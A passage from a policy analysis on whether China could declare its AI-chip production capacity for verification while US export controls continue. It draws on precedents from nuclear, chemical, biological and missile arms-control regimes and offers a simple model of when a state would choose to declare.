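| Yield doubled | 1,680,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| All 20,000 wafers moved to AI | 3,360,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

As in the earlier example, memory limits the state's output of AI chips. The state needs only about 1,500 of its 5,000 AI wafers a month to use up its HBM, so a denial campaign against its fabs would have to remove some 70 per cent of those wafers before chip output fell.

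If the state declares only the final total of 250,000 chips, it protects itself, because an outsider can no longer tell what limits production. The total is consistent with the memory shortage above, but also with abundant memory and a yield of about 10 per cent. In the second case, memory controls would have to be very tight to have any effect, and tools or engineering help would be better targets.

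Declaring only the total also removes the material balance, a check that declared inputs, outputs, losses and stocks agree with one another. With the full figures, inspectors know that 250,000 chips used 500,000 of the 1.68 million working dies. The state should have the other 1.18 million in storage or be able to show that it scrapped them. If it secretly bought 400,000 extra memory stacks and built 50,000 undeclared chips, the store would be 100,000 dies short. With only the total, inspectors could not detect that shortage because they would not know how many dies should be in storage. Some of this ability to check could be preserved if a body other than BIS held the detailed figures.

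A government that stores a surplus of more than a million dies is probably waiting for memory, and an export-control official would infer this from the surplus. An inspector would worry that a sudden supply of HBM could turn the dies into nearly 600,000 chips without any new wafers.

Public evidence only partly supports the example's inputs. Two dies and eight stacks match the general layout of Huawei's Ascend 910C. SMIC, China's leading foundry, publishes neither its yield nor the number of wafers it uses for AI chips, so both figures are assumptions. Two million stacks may be too high for domestic supply alone. The Committee reports that CXMT, China's main memory maker, had not reached mass production of HBM, leaving China with virtually no domestic supply and dependent on imports and stockpiles. The example's output is close to the limit of about 200,000 advanced chips that US officials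 estimated for Huawei in 2025, but this does not show that memory limited Huawei's production.

The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo suggest how much old stock can matter. Nearly three million of them would equal about 21 months of the hypothetical fabs' output of working dies. A declaration that covered only current production would omit them.

The bottleneck can also move. If the state's supply of HBM rose to 6.72 million stacks a year, memory would support the same 840,000 chips as the wafer supply. Above that level, the wafer figures would be more sensitive than the memory figures. Drafters who had chosen to protect only the memory data would have to revisit that choice as the industry grew.

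### Whether export controls already reduce disclosure

If denying exports makes production data dangerous to disclose, Chinese companies should already publish less of it. SMIC's quarterly reports offer some support for this. They used to divide revenue by process generation, but SMIC dropped that breakdown in the early 2020s, though it still reported total capacity and how much of it was in use. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, with the strictest terms for items that only the most advanced processes need. The breakdown would have shown investors, and BIS, how much SMIC earned from its more advanced lines. But a company might also hide this from competitors, and we can't tell the two motives apart from SMIC's decision alone.

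Kharon, a firm that sells sanctions data, identified six smaller Chinese chip suppliers that had taken investment from Huawei, directly or through one of its funds, and sought to list on the stock market in Shanghai. Each left its largest customer unnamed in its prospectus. MaxOne Semiconductor, which makes probe cards for testing chips before packaging, reported that a "Company B" had provided more than a third of its sales for three years running. Triductor Technology, which designs communication chips, attributed 53 per cent of its sales to a "Company A".

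Kharon concludes from filings, investment records and recruitment material that the common customer is probably Huawei or its chip design arm, HiSilicon. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed, and neither MaxOne nor Huawei answered Kharon's questions. The customer's identity was poorly hidden in any case, since MaxOne had advertised its work with HiSilicon in job postings. A formal declaration would add certainty and exact quantities to what outsiders could already guess.

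The best evidence that controls caused the secrecy is how Triductor's disclosures changed over time. In 2017 a Triductor job posting named HiSilicon as the team's client. By 2021 a similar posting referred only to a leading domestic chip design company, and Triductor had removed some of its online references to Huawei. The timing fits the Huawei controls of 2019 and 2020. Jacob Feldgoise, a supply-chain analyst at Georgetown University, told Kharon that the most obvious reason for the secrecy was that no partner of Huawei wanted to end up on the Entity List. He also cited worsening relations between the two countries and possible orders from state agencies to conceal information.

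A wish to hide ties to listed firms does not fully explain the masking in MaxOne's prospectus, which named its second- and third-largest customers, accounting for 22 and 14 per cent of sales, although both were already on the Entity List. Naming Huawei may be riskier, or Huawei may have asked for anonymity. Kharon also selected the six companies because they fitted a pattern. Without knowing how many other Chinese suppliers mask large customers, including suppliers with no link to Huawei, it is hard to say how much of the masking comes from export controls.

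China's government has also acted against an outside source of information. In October 2025 its commerce ministry put TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, on its unreliable entity list and barred Chinese organisations from sharing data with it. The year before, TechInsights had found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei AI processor. The ministry accused the organisations listed in that round of helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies, among other things. That is close to the reason this theory predicts. But the listing came during a sharp trade dispute, when both governments were looking for ways to retaliate, and it does not stop TechInsights from taking apart chips it buys outside China.

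The main evidence on the other side comes from the memory maker CXMT (2025), which filed a long draft prospectus in Shanghai at the end of December 2025. CXMT had good reason to fear American attention, since it is the main Chinese firm trying to make HBM, but it still told investors that its capacity ranked first in China and fourth in the world for DRAM, the type of memory from which manufacturers build HBM. It reported that its gross margin rose from minus 3 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in the first half of 2025. The filing also explains how CXMT would spend the 29.5 billion yuan it hoped to raise, including on upgrades to existing production lines, and has chapters on major customers, suppliers and fixed assets. It lists export controls on equipment and materials among the company's risks, which amounts to publicly admitting that CXMT depends on imports.

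CXMT had something to gain from this openness. Investors will not put up billions of yuan without information, and the stock exchange sets rules on what a company must tell them. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state already publishes any fact whose disclosure helps it, with or without an agreement, and the same reasoning applies to a company raising capital. CXMT gave investors its finances and expansion plans, but its opening statement to them discussed its DDR5 and LPDDR5 memory for computers and phones, not HBM. China's chip companies evidently still disclose information under export controls, but a verifier can't expect them to reveal, when they sell shares, the yields, memory stocks and repair arrangements that a material balance would need.

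## How earlier agreements combined denial with verification

For half a century, states have used export controls and verification at the same time, often on the same country. Inspectors counted its uranium or visited its chemical plants while other governments decided which related goods it could buy. In each case, the important questions for anyone drafting a capacity declaration are whether declared data reached the officials who refused exports and whether the declaring state continued to make declarations.

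### Nuclear supply in exchange for safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, combines denial with verification most directly. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. These states declare their nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. The treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear trade, but it bars parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, unless safeguards will cover the material.

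After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on common export rules but issue their own licences. For years, a member could still sell a reactor to a state that put only that reactor under safeguards. Iraq then exposed another gap when it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material but still built a secret enrichment programme, partly with ordinary industrial equipment from abroad.

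The suppliers responded after the 1991 Gulf War. In a 1992 speech, *Arms Control, Disarmament and Security in the Post-Cold War World*, Australia's foreign minister welcomed the Group's new controls on 65 dual-use items, goods with both nuclear and civilian uses, and its new common supply policy. The policy limited sales of reactors and nuclear fuel to states that had placed all their nuclear activities under safeguards, so a government that wanted to import a reactor now had a commercial reason to declare all of them.

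The suppliers remained reluctant to export enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce weapons material, even to states in good standing. In 2008 they exempted India, which has never joined the NPT, from the full-safeguards condition, showing that a strong enough political interest could override the rule.

Licensing officials ordinarily have to know whether a safeguards agreement is in force and whether the IAEA has reported a violation, but they don't need details from the declarations, such as which valve a plant is short of. The IAEA must also protect the industrial secrets it learns. A similar arrangement for chips would let BIS learn that China's declaration was complete and consistent without learning SMIC's yield. But it would give China an incentive to declare only if declaring let it buy something it otherwise could not. At present BIS presumes denial of license applications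 for the most advanced chips, however open China might be.

### Chemical controls after a promise to review them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the chip case because its declarations cover ordinary industry. Besides any weapons, parties declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. Donald Mahley, the US special negotiator for chemical and biological arms control, explained in Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that economics confines production of the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons to a limited number of plants, and that those ingredients are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment. Failure to declare such a plant would therefore itself arouse suspicion. Advanced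 fabs are also few and recognisable, so the same reasoning applies to them.

Export controls on chemicals came before the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to UNMOVIC (2005), then the UN inspection body for Iraq, a UN mission found in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war, and several governments began to license exports of chemicals that could go into them. In 1985 some of these governments formed the Australia Group, an informal body that harmonises national controls. The Convention later added restrictions, but only on trade with states outside it. For the first three years, a party needed an end-use certificate to send these states chemicals on the Convention's second and third lists. After that, it could not trade second-list chemicals with them at all.

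This left open whether the Group's members should keep their own controls on states that had joined the Convention and were obeying it. On 6 August 1992, shortly before negotiators finished the text, the Group promised at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that its members would review their controls "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties in full compliance. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an editorial in the CWC Bulletin, took this to mean that the Group had been a stop-gap. It argued that if the Convention created enough confidence that no party was seeking chemical weapons, governments could monitor the trade without inhibiting it.

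Members repeated the undertaking but kept the controls. In November 1992 a British minister told Parliament that the Group would review its work for consistency with the Convention, and that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls (Hansard, 1992). By June 1993 members were discussing how to harmonise controls on re-exports, the Australia Group reported. The Australia Group's communiqué (1994) reaffirmed the August 1992 statement and argued that the Group's licensing was consistent with the Convention's promise of free chemical trade, because the licences served only to prevent help to banned weapons programmes. In 2002 members extended their controls to the transfer of knowledge for the first time, according to the Acronym Institute. When the Australia Group (2026) met in Paris this June, it had 42 countries and the European Union as participants and was still coordinating export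 controls.

Iran and other non-aligned states have long complained that these controls discriminate against parties that accept inspections. In 1993 the Group had 25 members, none from Africa and only one each from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America, and the editors warned in their editorial that even fully compliant states would see the Group as discriminatory.

The members also had reason to keep their controls, because a state can sign the Convention and cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Suppliers that had dropped their controls when Syria joined would have been selling chemicals to a government that still had chemical weapons. The undertaking left room for this caution, since it stated an aim without a date and did not specify who would judge whether a party was in full compliance.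 A Chinese negotiator offered a similar clause on chips would have good reason to ask for both a date and a named judge.

Despite the quarrel, parties kept declaring their plants, and by July 2023 the possessor states had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons. The declarations did little to help the Group choose what to control. It had drawn up its first lists after Iraq's purchases of the 1980s, more than a decade before the OPCW received any declarations.

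### The biological weapons protocol

In the biological case, the United States rejected the verification regime and kept the export controls. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its parties negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants and then accept visits. By July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a final decision, according to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). On 25 July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the United States could not support the text even with changes. The negotiations collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

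Mahley's main complaint was that the protocol would not detect cheating. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and their number and locations kept changing. Any list of them would therefore be close to a random selection. Inspectors would visit only a sample of the listed facilities, and most visits would be in countries unlikely to have weapons programmes.

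Mahley then argued that even this weak system would put American secrets at risk, some of them commercial. These included a company's overall production capacity, which he said would reveal the size of its market and its potential profits. This is an awkward precedent for American negotiators who would now ask China to declare its chip-making capacity. He also said that a firm that often used the draft's safeguards for confidential information might look guilty, and could clear itself only by revealing what it had tried to protect.

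His other worry about secrecy was biodefence, the research that protects troops and civilians against germ weapons. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any state in the talks. A full declaration would expose weaknesses in the country's defences, while a partial one would let another state hide weapons work in facilities it did not have to declare.

Daley lists export controls beside commercial confidentiality and biodefence among the disputes that sank the talks, but the American record does not give the three equal weight. When Mahley summed up the draft's faults, he said that it would not improve verification and would endanger national security and confidential business information. He did not mention export controls. Kellerhals (2001) reports in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* that a senior official in Washington named three risks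 the same day: to biodefence, intellectual property and the integrity of export control regimes, in that order. The official also said that American agencies had agreed on about 37 objections, so no single issue can have decided the matter.

Mahley spent longer on export controls than on either form of secrecy, and his language was harsher. He quoted another delegation's demand that parallel export control regimes dissolve once the protocol was in force, and he called any attempt to weaken existing tools "flatly unacceptable". According to Washington File (2001), he had told Congress earlier that month that the issue attracted disagreement about the purpose of the negotiations. He also rejected the idea that the United States should make trade commitments in exchange for better verification. China would almost certainly ask for the same exchange in an agreement on chips.

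Pearson and colleagues replied that the draft did not endanger export controls. Its Article 7 required every party to review its rules on transfers of dangerous agents and equipment and, if necessary, to write new ones. They argued that Mahley was attacking a speech by another delegation rather than the draft. They were committed supporters of the protocol, but the wording they quote supports them on this point. American officials may still have feared that a new treaty organisation would give opponents of the Australia Group a permanent place to attack it.

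Export controls therefore look like something the United States would not have compromised on, but not the main reason it walked away. Its doubts about verification and fears for secrecy would probably have been enough. No country ever made declarations under the protocol, so nobody learned whether they would have helped the suppliers. As an alternative to the protocol, American officials proposed expanding the Australia Group's work on surveillance and control of sensitive technology.

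### Iraq's imports and the names of its suppliers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council expected to lift the general trade embargo then in force one day and wanted to monitor what Iraq bought afterwards, so in March 1996 it unanimously adopted resolution 1051 (United Nations, *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism*, 1996). The Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1995) sets out the detailed design, which is the most useful model here for tracking imports of chip-making inputs.

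Iraq and the supplier's government both had to notify the UN before a listed item was shipped, giving the supplier, the goods, the buyer and the expected date. The notices went to a joint unit of the IAEA and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq, and each transaction received its own number. Inspectors could then tag equipment as it arrived, look for it later at the declared site and compare total imports with what civilian industry could plausibly use. If they found an item that nobody had reported, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned programme, and the item would be subject to disposal.

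A sale is harder to conceal when two parties report it independently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that China reported importing 1.9 million HBM stacks in a year while the memory makers' governments reported shipments of two million. At eight stacks per chip, the missing 100,000 stacks would be enough for 12,500 chips, and inspectors would know which shipments to ask about.

The Council tried to keep this reporting separate from licensing. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996) described the mechanism as a way to provide timely information, not as a system of international licences. It would not affect existing or future non-proliferation regimes, and each government could still impose stricter controls. The resolution restricted the notices to the two inspection bodies. While sanctions lasted, the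 Council's embargo committee would still decide on individual sales.

The two systems were nevertheless meant to share some information. Governments' reports of exports they had refused would help inspectors spot possible banned activity. If inspectors found that Iraq was importing more of a dual-use item than its civilian needs could explain, they would first tell Iraq to stop buying it, then send a circular to all states recommending that they sign no new contracts for it. Inspection data could therefore lead to a new denial, but only for a stated reason and after Iraq had received notice.

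One speaker in the UN Security Council debate argued that monitoring would encourage foreign companies to trade with a compliant Iraq. Such trade never happened on the terms the Council had planned. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and the main trade sanctions lasted until the American-led invasion of 2003. UNMOVIC (2006), which had replaced UNSCOM, later judged that import and export monitoring had provided a high degree of confidence that Iraq had not diverted dual-use goods to banned work. Searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion, which fits that judgement. But the embargo blocked many purchases throughout, so the monitoring was never tested under open trade. The UN was also assessing a system that its own inspectors had run.

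Iraq's declaration of December 2002, which ran to almost 12,000 pages, tested how well an international body could keep supplier names confidential. All 15 members of the Security Council had agreed to wait the seven to ten days UN experts would need to remove anything that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. American officials then decided not to wait. According to Preston (2002), they persuaded the other permanent members, obtained a full copy, and copied it for Britain, France, Russia and China. The Bush administration wanted to compare the document with its own intelligence and look for omissions.

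In UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration ready* (2002), Hans Blix, then head of UNMOVIC, said his staff were only taking "cookbooks for proliferation" out of Iraq's declaration. They also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. The ten non-permanent members of the Security Council received about 3,000 edited pages, according to RFE/RL (2002).

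Inspectors wanted to protect these names because they relied on suppliers' help. They had often uncovered middlemen and front companies by asking suppliers what they had sold and to whom, then checking the answers against Iraqi records. *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Blix as saying that no foreign supplier would ever give inspectors information again if he published the names. His staff also worried about legal liability for firms that had sold, say, a fermenter they believed would be used to make beer. Governments on the Council also had a motive to withhold the names, which might embarrass their companies.

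The redaction was imperfect. According to Dawn, a diplomat who saw the edited version said it looked rushed and some West German and Swiss company names were still legible. A 1999 UN report had already disclosed several suppliers by accident. When UNMOVIC later published a history of Iraq's purchases, it deliberately left out supplier countries, companies and individuals.

The confidentiality rules kept most names from the public and from small states, but they did not keep Iraq's declaration from the United States, the government most hostile to it. American officials defended the secrecy by saying that a full text could have shown other countries what Iraq still needed, and that some of America's enemies might have supplied it. The United States already supported an embargo on Iraq, so it had little need of the declaration to decide what to deny. In the chip case, a declaration would show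 the United States what China still needed, and the United States could then withhold those goods. China could refuse such terms because, unlike Iraq, it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and has not lost a war.

### Iran's procurement channel

Iran's case comes closest to what a Chinese official would fear, because information gathered for verification became grounds for denial. In 2003 Iran admitted to a centrifuge programme that it had hidden for 18 years. IAEA reports, based on Iranian statements and inspectors' findings, identified some of the companies involved. In December 2006 the Security Council banned sales of enrichment equipment to Iran and froze the assets of a list of organisations. The list included the companies Farayand Technique and Pars Trash, and their entries cited their role in the centrifuge programme, as identified in IAEA reports.

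Iran responded to this pressure by disclosing less. It had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported it to the Council. The protocol gives inspectors wider access and more information. After further sanctions in March 2007, Iran stopped giving the IAEA early notice of new plants. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom.

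Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and close monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal also set up a procurement channel through which Iran could lawfully buy sensitive goods. If a company wanted to sell Iran an item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, its government sent the Security Council a proposal naming the item and the end user. A working group of the deal's participants, including Iran and the United States, normally had 20 working days to review the proposal, and one objection could block the sale. The IAEA could visit the places where Iran meant to use the most sensitive items, and the exporting state could check the use of dual-use goods. Buying listed goods outside the channel would breach the deal, which made an unexplained import much easier to interpret.

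The channel licensed purchases under a verified agreement, so Iran, the state that feared denial, took part in the discussions where others decided. American officials could also see what Iran wanted to buy. The deal kept the discussions confidential, but the United States was a participant, and it still had its own broad trade embargo on Iran. Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first years, partly because many banks and suppliers still feared American penalties, so in practice there was little for American officials to see.

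The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions by November. Iran began to exceed the limits on enrichment in mid-2019 but let the extra monitoring continue until February 2021. It then stopped applying the Additional Protocol again and ended the monitoring that went beyond its basic NPT obligations. Inspectors lost access to data on uranium ore concentrate, heavy water, centrifuge production, and stocks of rotor tubes and bellows, the thin-walled parts used to build centrifuges. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured it, Iran removed the agency's cameras from several sites. The IAEA has since reported that it cannot reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made during the gap in monitoring.

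Throughout this period Iran kept declaring its nuclear material under the basic safeguards agreement, but it withheld information on how fast it could build more enrichment machines. The equivalent information for chips would be wafer starts, tool counts and spare parts. If China came to regret a declaration, it might stop reporting these figures first and keep reporting simpler totals.

Sanctions, assassination and sabotage all contributed to the breakdown. Days after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons programme, Iran's parliament passed the law that ended the monitoring. The law also tied continued access to sanctions relief. In June 2021 saboteurs struck a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts and had IAEA cameras. Iran kept inspectors from replacing the cameras for months and said the attackers might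 have hacked them, which the IAEA's director rejected as absurd. Iran's government had come to see monitoring of its component factories as a danger. The procurement channel ended when UN sanctions returned in September 2025, three months after Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

### Missile treaties beside the Soviet embargo

The Cold War provides the only long record of a denial regime and a verification regime between two superpowers. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on strategic goods to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom met in Paris and worked by informal agreement, and its lists covered computers, telecommunications and metalworking machinery. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, reports that American officials shifted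 their attention during the 1970s from finished products to design and manufacturing know-how. A 1976 Pentagon report argued for controlling computers in commercial use, on the grounds that they would improve Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. By then CoCom was targeting Soviet industrial capacity, much as BIS now targets China's.

Over the same period the two governments agreed to limit their missiles. Under the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements of 1972, each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979 but never ratified, came with agreed figures for each side's forces. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two sides exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and sites, allowed short-notice inspections and destroyed nearly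 2,700 missiles.

The INF Treaty put foreign inspectors at missile plants. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which the Soviet Union assembled at Votkinsk. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20, so American inspectors watched the plant's exits for 13 years. They measured vehicles large enough to hold a missile and could take X-ray-type images of some containers, but they had no right to tour the production floor. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans could establish what left Votkinsk without learning which machine tools or electronics the plant lacked.

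Export denial and arms-control verification hardly affected each other, and both could become more demanding at once. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom rules by selling milling machines that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The discovery led to pressure for stricter enforcement of the embargo, but Reagan and Gorbachev still signed the INF Treaty that December. The Soviet Union had no reason to think that disclosing a list of its missiles would help the Japanese government decide which machine tool exports to block.

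The embargo mattered, although its exact effect is unknown. In 1978, the Pentagon official who ran American export controls estimated that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to a US lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the inefficiency of the Soviet economy may have mattered more than the embargo. So the Soviet government accepted verification while denial was putting real pressure on its industry, at least in electronics.

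The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, shows a risk of rivals sharing trade data directly. Its 42 participants, including Russia, exchange information about exports of arms and dual-use technology without an independent intermediary. As relations worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the control lists and used the exchange to gather intelligence, according to the same study.

Votkinsk shows that inspectors can verify a factory from its gate, but conditions there were unusually easy. Missiles were enormous and the parties destroyed them by the thousand, whereas a packaging line can turn out hundreds of thousands of chips that fit in ordinary boxes. Counting at the exit is still an attractive model for packaging plants, but inspectors would also have to rule out undeclared exits and lines.

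### Where the two coexisted

The table compares the cases. Its judgements about whether declared data was used to support denial are based on the published record, so they could miss secret use.

| Case | What states declared | What others withheld | Did declarations feed denial? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material and plant designs | Nuclear goods from states without full safeguards; enrichment technology more widely | Ordinarily only through the fact of compliance | Both have lasted, with an exception for India |
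| Chemical Weapons Convention and Australia Group | Weapons and relevant chemical plants | Licensed chemicals and equipment, even from some parties | Little sign of it; the first control lists came earlier | Both have lasted, with complaints of discrimination |
| Biological weapons protocol | Nothing, since it never came into force | Agents and equipment on Australia Group lists | Not tested | Verification failed; controls grew |
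| Iraq | Weapons programmes, imports and suppliers | Most trade, then dual-use goods | Yes, by design, if imports exceeded civilian needs | Worked under coercion, never under open trade |
| Iran | Nuclear material, centrifuge parts and planned purchases | Nuclear and dual-use goods, and much other trade | Yes in 2006; unclear for the procurement channel | Iran cut industrial data as pressure returned |
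| CoCom with SALT and INF | Missiles, launchers and their sites | Computers, machine tools and know-how | Almost certainly not | Both lasted until the end of the Cold War |

The six cases differ too much to yield firm rules, but denial and verification coexisted most easily when declarations did not help suppliers choose what to withhold. The missile treaties met this condition because of what they counted, and nuclear safeguards largely met it because licensing officials needed to know only whether a country was complying. When the declared data did reveal a weakness, confidentiality helped keep it from the public and third countries, but was much less effective against a powerful government that sat on the body receiving the data.

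Rewards also gave states a reason to disclose. States that accepted full nuclear safeguards gained access to nuclear supply, and the procurement channel was meant to give Iran something similar. When the United States withdrew the wider benefits of the deal, Iran eventually stopped making the disclosures that went furthest beyond its older obligations. The Australia Group is the main counterexample. It kept controls that compliant states resented, but those states continued to make declarations under the Convention. They could do so because the controls rarely threatened their chemical industries, and they kept a reason to stay because the Convention's own rules would have reduced their trade if they left.

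Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, China declares a very large chemical industry to the OPCW, while Australia Group members require licences for some exports to China. But those controls apply to many countries, and China can make most of the listed chemicals itself.

None of these agreements brought a major power to declare in detail an industry that its rival had singled out for denial, as China would if it declared its chip-making capacity. The Soviet Union was a major power under embargo, but it declared missiles, while CoCom withheld machine tools and computers. Iran declared the industry whose supply of parts others wanted to cut off, but it was far weaker, and it stopped declaring it when it judged the exposure too harmful.

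## Deciding what happens to the controls once declarations begin

No earlier agreement shows what a supplier should do with its export controls once the state they target begins to declare the industry they restrict. The drafters of a chip agreement would have to decide this themselves. They have five broad choices and could apply different ones to different goods.

| Choice | What China gets | What the US gives up | How a US breach would show | How easily the US could reverse it |
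|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every control and promise nothing | Nothing beyond the agreement itself | Nothing | There is no promise to break | Nothing to reverse |
| Keep controls under a non-use pledge | Some protection for declared facts | Freedom to act on what it reads | Rarely, since sources and motives are secret | At once, perhaps unnoticed |
| Standstill | A period without new controls | Freedom to close gaps | Clearly in published rules, less so in private letters and slow licensing | At once, but usually in public |
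| Relax named controls | Chips or tools it cannot buy now | Part of its lead | Promised licences do not arrive | Future sales stop, but delivered goods stay |
| Joint licensing | A vote on trade | Sole control over its licences | Unrecorded shipments or habitual vetoes | Slowly, by leaving the agreement |

### A rule for whether to declare

A government in China's position can compare these choices with a simple rule. It declares if

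$$V > p \times L$$

where *V* is the agreement's value to it, *p* the chance that its data is used against it, and *L* the resulting loss. Only harm that the declaration adds should count. If Washington would have cut off the same memory anyway, that loss is not a cost of declaring.

The hypothetical state in the earlier example makes only 250,000 AI chips a year because it cannot get more HBM. Suppose its declaration helps a rival halve that HBM supply, and the state needs three years to develop a substitute. It would lose 125,000 chips a year, or 375,000 in all. Suppose also that the state values the agreement's limits on its rival as highly as 150,000 chips of its own.

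| Terms | *V* | *p* | *p* × *L* | Does it declare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls stay, with no promise | 150,000 | 0.6 | 225,000 | No |
| The rival also sells it 100,000 chips | 250,000 | 0.6 | 225,000 | Yes |

With the sales, the state declares even though it still expects its rival to misuse the data. Without them, it declares only if it puts the chance of misuse below 40 per cent (150,000 divided by 375,000). A pledge or a standstill would have to bring the state's estimate below that level by itself.

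The rule leaves out the option of signing and then declaring falsely. It also assumes a government that accepts any bet with a positive average return. A government that fears dependence on foreign suppliers would want *V* to be well above the break-even point.

### Keeping every control

The American case for conceding nothing starts from how much the controls already limit China's computing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the published product plans of Nvidia and Huawei after the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China. He calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates, it would produce about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Three million H200s would give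 China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. He concluded that the controls were working and should stay.

McGuire also thinks China's refusal to import the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If he is right, China wants American chips more than it admits, and an offer to sell them would raise *V* by more than China's public statements suggest. McGuire does not make that argument himself, since he opposes the sales. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said after the September 2026 summit that dialogue could build confidence, though its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow.

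Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they expect China to sign an agreement in order to cheat on it while the United States complies. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible against such an adversary. They want Washington to deny China as many inputs as it can and to press its allies to do the same. According to a note to the article, Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing the verification argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

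That argument is stronger against limits on AI software than against a declaration of chip-making capacity. Its premise is that nobody can inspect computing time, model weights or engineering talent, but the declaration would cover none of these. The article itself names lithography tools and advanced packaging as chokepoints, and inspectors could count both if China let them in. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that China would not give inspectors honest access, and that Washington can deny tools without China's cooperation.

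Other analysts doubt that the controls are worth so much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling undermines them, that developers such as China's DeepSeek now get more out of each chip, and that national advantage increasingly depends on how widely people use AI. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, so its disagreement with McGuire is mostly about how much a shortage of chips holds China back. It recommends that the US and its allies add other controls, such as limits on computing power for training and checks on who uses AI through the cloud.

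If Chatham House is right, the controls will lose value as a concession, so Washington would get more for them now than in a few years. Even Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints will lose half their effectiveness in five to ten years.

The Chinese government objects to the controls both on principle and because of the harm they do. In June 2026 its commerce ministry told the United States to stop "discriminatory measures", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that in November the foreign ministry called the new chip rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for applying American law abroad. Neither ministry offered production data in return for relief. After these public statements, the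 government would find it hard to justify giving factory data to Washington while every control stayed in force.

### Promising not to use the data

Washington could pledge not to use declared information to design or enforce export controls. This non-use pledge seems to be the smallest concession it could make, because every existing control would stay in place. No published proposal appears to specify how such a pledge would apply to chip data, so the analysis here is inferred from how the American system works.

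The first difficulty is that the United States may already know what China declares. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips, because it lacked HBM. If a Chinese declaration confirmed this and BIS tightened its memory controls a month later, BIS could truthfully say that the shortage was already public knowledge. But the declaration might still have affected the decision. An official who only suspected a shortage might not think a new ban worth a quarrel with South Korea, whose firms make most HBM, and might change his mind once China confirmed it. The pledge would have to specify whether acting on a suspicion that a declaration has confirmed counts as using the declaration.

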